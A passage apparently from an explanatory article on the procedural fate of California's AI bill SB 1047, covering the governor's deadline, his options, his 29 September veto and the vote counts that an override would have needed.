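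| 3 September | Date of the enrolled text |
| 9 September, 3 p.m. | The Senate presents the bill to the governor |
| 29 September | The governor vetoes it |

Newsom had until 30 September to decide, as Andrews reported in early September. A California governor normally has 12 days after receiving a bill, which would have made the deadline 21 September. But at the end of a two-year session, Article IV, section 10 of the state constitution sets a 30 September deadline for bills that the legislature passes before 1 September and the governor has on or after that date. The exception is practical because hundreds of bills reach the governor's office within a few weeks.

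Newsom's deadline to act on the bill was fixed at 30 September, so the 11 days between the Senate vote and presentation gave him no extra time.

Newsom could sign the bill, veto it and return it to the Senate with his objections, or do nothing, in which case it would have become law without his signature. A California governor cannot kill a bill by leaving it unsigned, as a US president sometimes can after Congress adjourns.

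Newsom could not approve just part of the bill either, because California governors can cut or remove only individual items of spending, and SB 1047 appropriated no money. He also could not send it back for changes, because the legislature had finished passing ordinary bills on 31 August. Members who hoped he would get them a better version would have needed new legislation the following year.

### The veto and the votes for an override

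Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on Sunday 29 September, 20 days after receiving it and a day before the deadline. He wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

The legislature can override a veto if two thirds of all members in each chamber vote to do so. As with an ordinary majority, absent members and vacant seats count against the bill.

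| Chamber | Seats | Votes needed | Ayes in August | Difference | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 80 | 54 | 48 | 6 short | 62 |
| Senate | 40 | 27 | 30 | 3 to spare | 31 |

The Senate had passed the bill with enough votes to override a veto, but the Assembly was six ayes short. Nine Assembly Democrats had not voted in August, two of them because they were ill, and six of the nine would have been enough if all 48 supporters had voted aye again. Without the two Republican supporters, the bill would have needed eight more ayes from those nine and the seven Democrats who had voted no.

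Democrats had enough seats in both chambers to override a veto by Newsom without Republican votes. But the August votes are a poor guide to how they would have voted on an override, because supporting a colleague's bill was much less politically risky for a Democrat than publicly overruling a governor of the same party. Wiener had pointed out in July that the legislature had not overridden a veto in almost half a century.

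The legislature still had time to try to override the veto. The constitution's ban on passing bills after 31 August exempts vetoed bills, and about two months of the session remained. But both chambers had finished their regular business, and members would have had to return for a vote.

The last entry in the bill's history, for 29 September, reads "Consideration of Governor's veto pending". FastDemocracy lists a Senate floor analysis dated 10 October, which staff apparently prepared after the veto. The session ended on 30 November without an override vote, and CalMatters lists the bill as failed.
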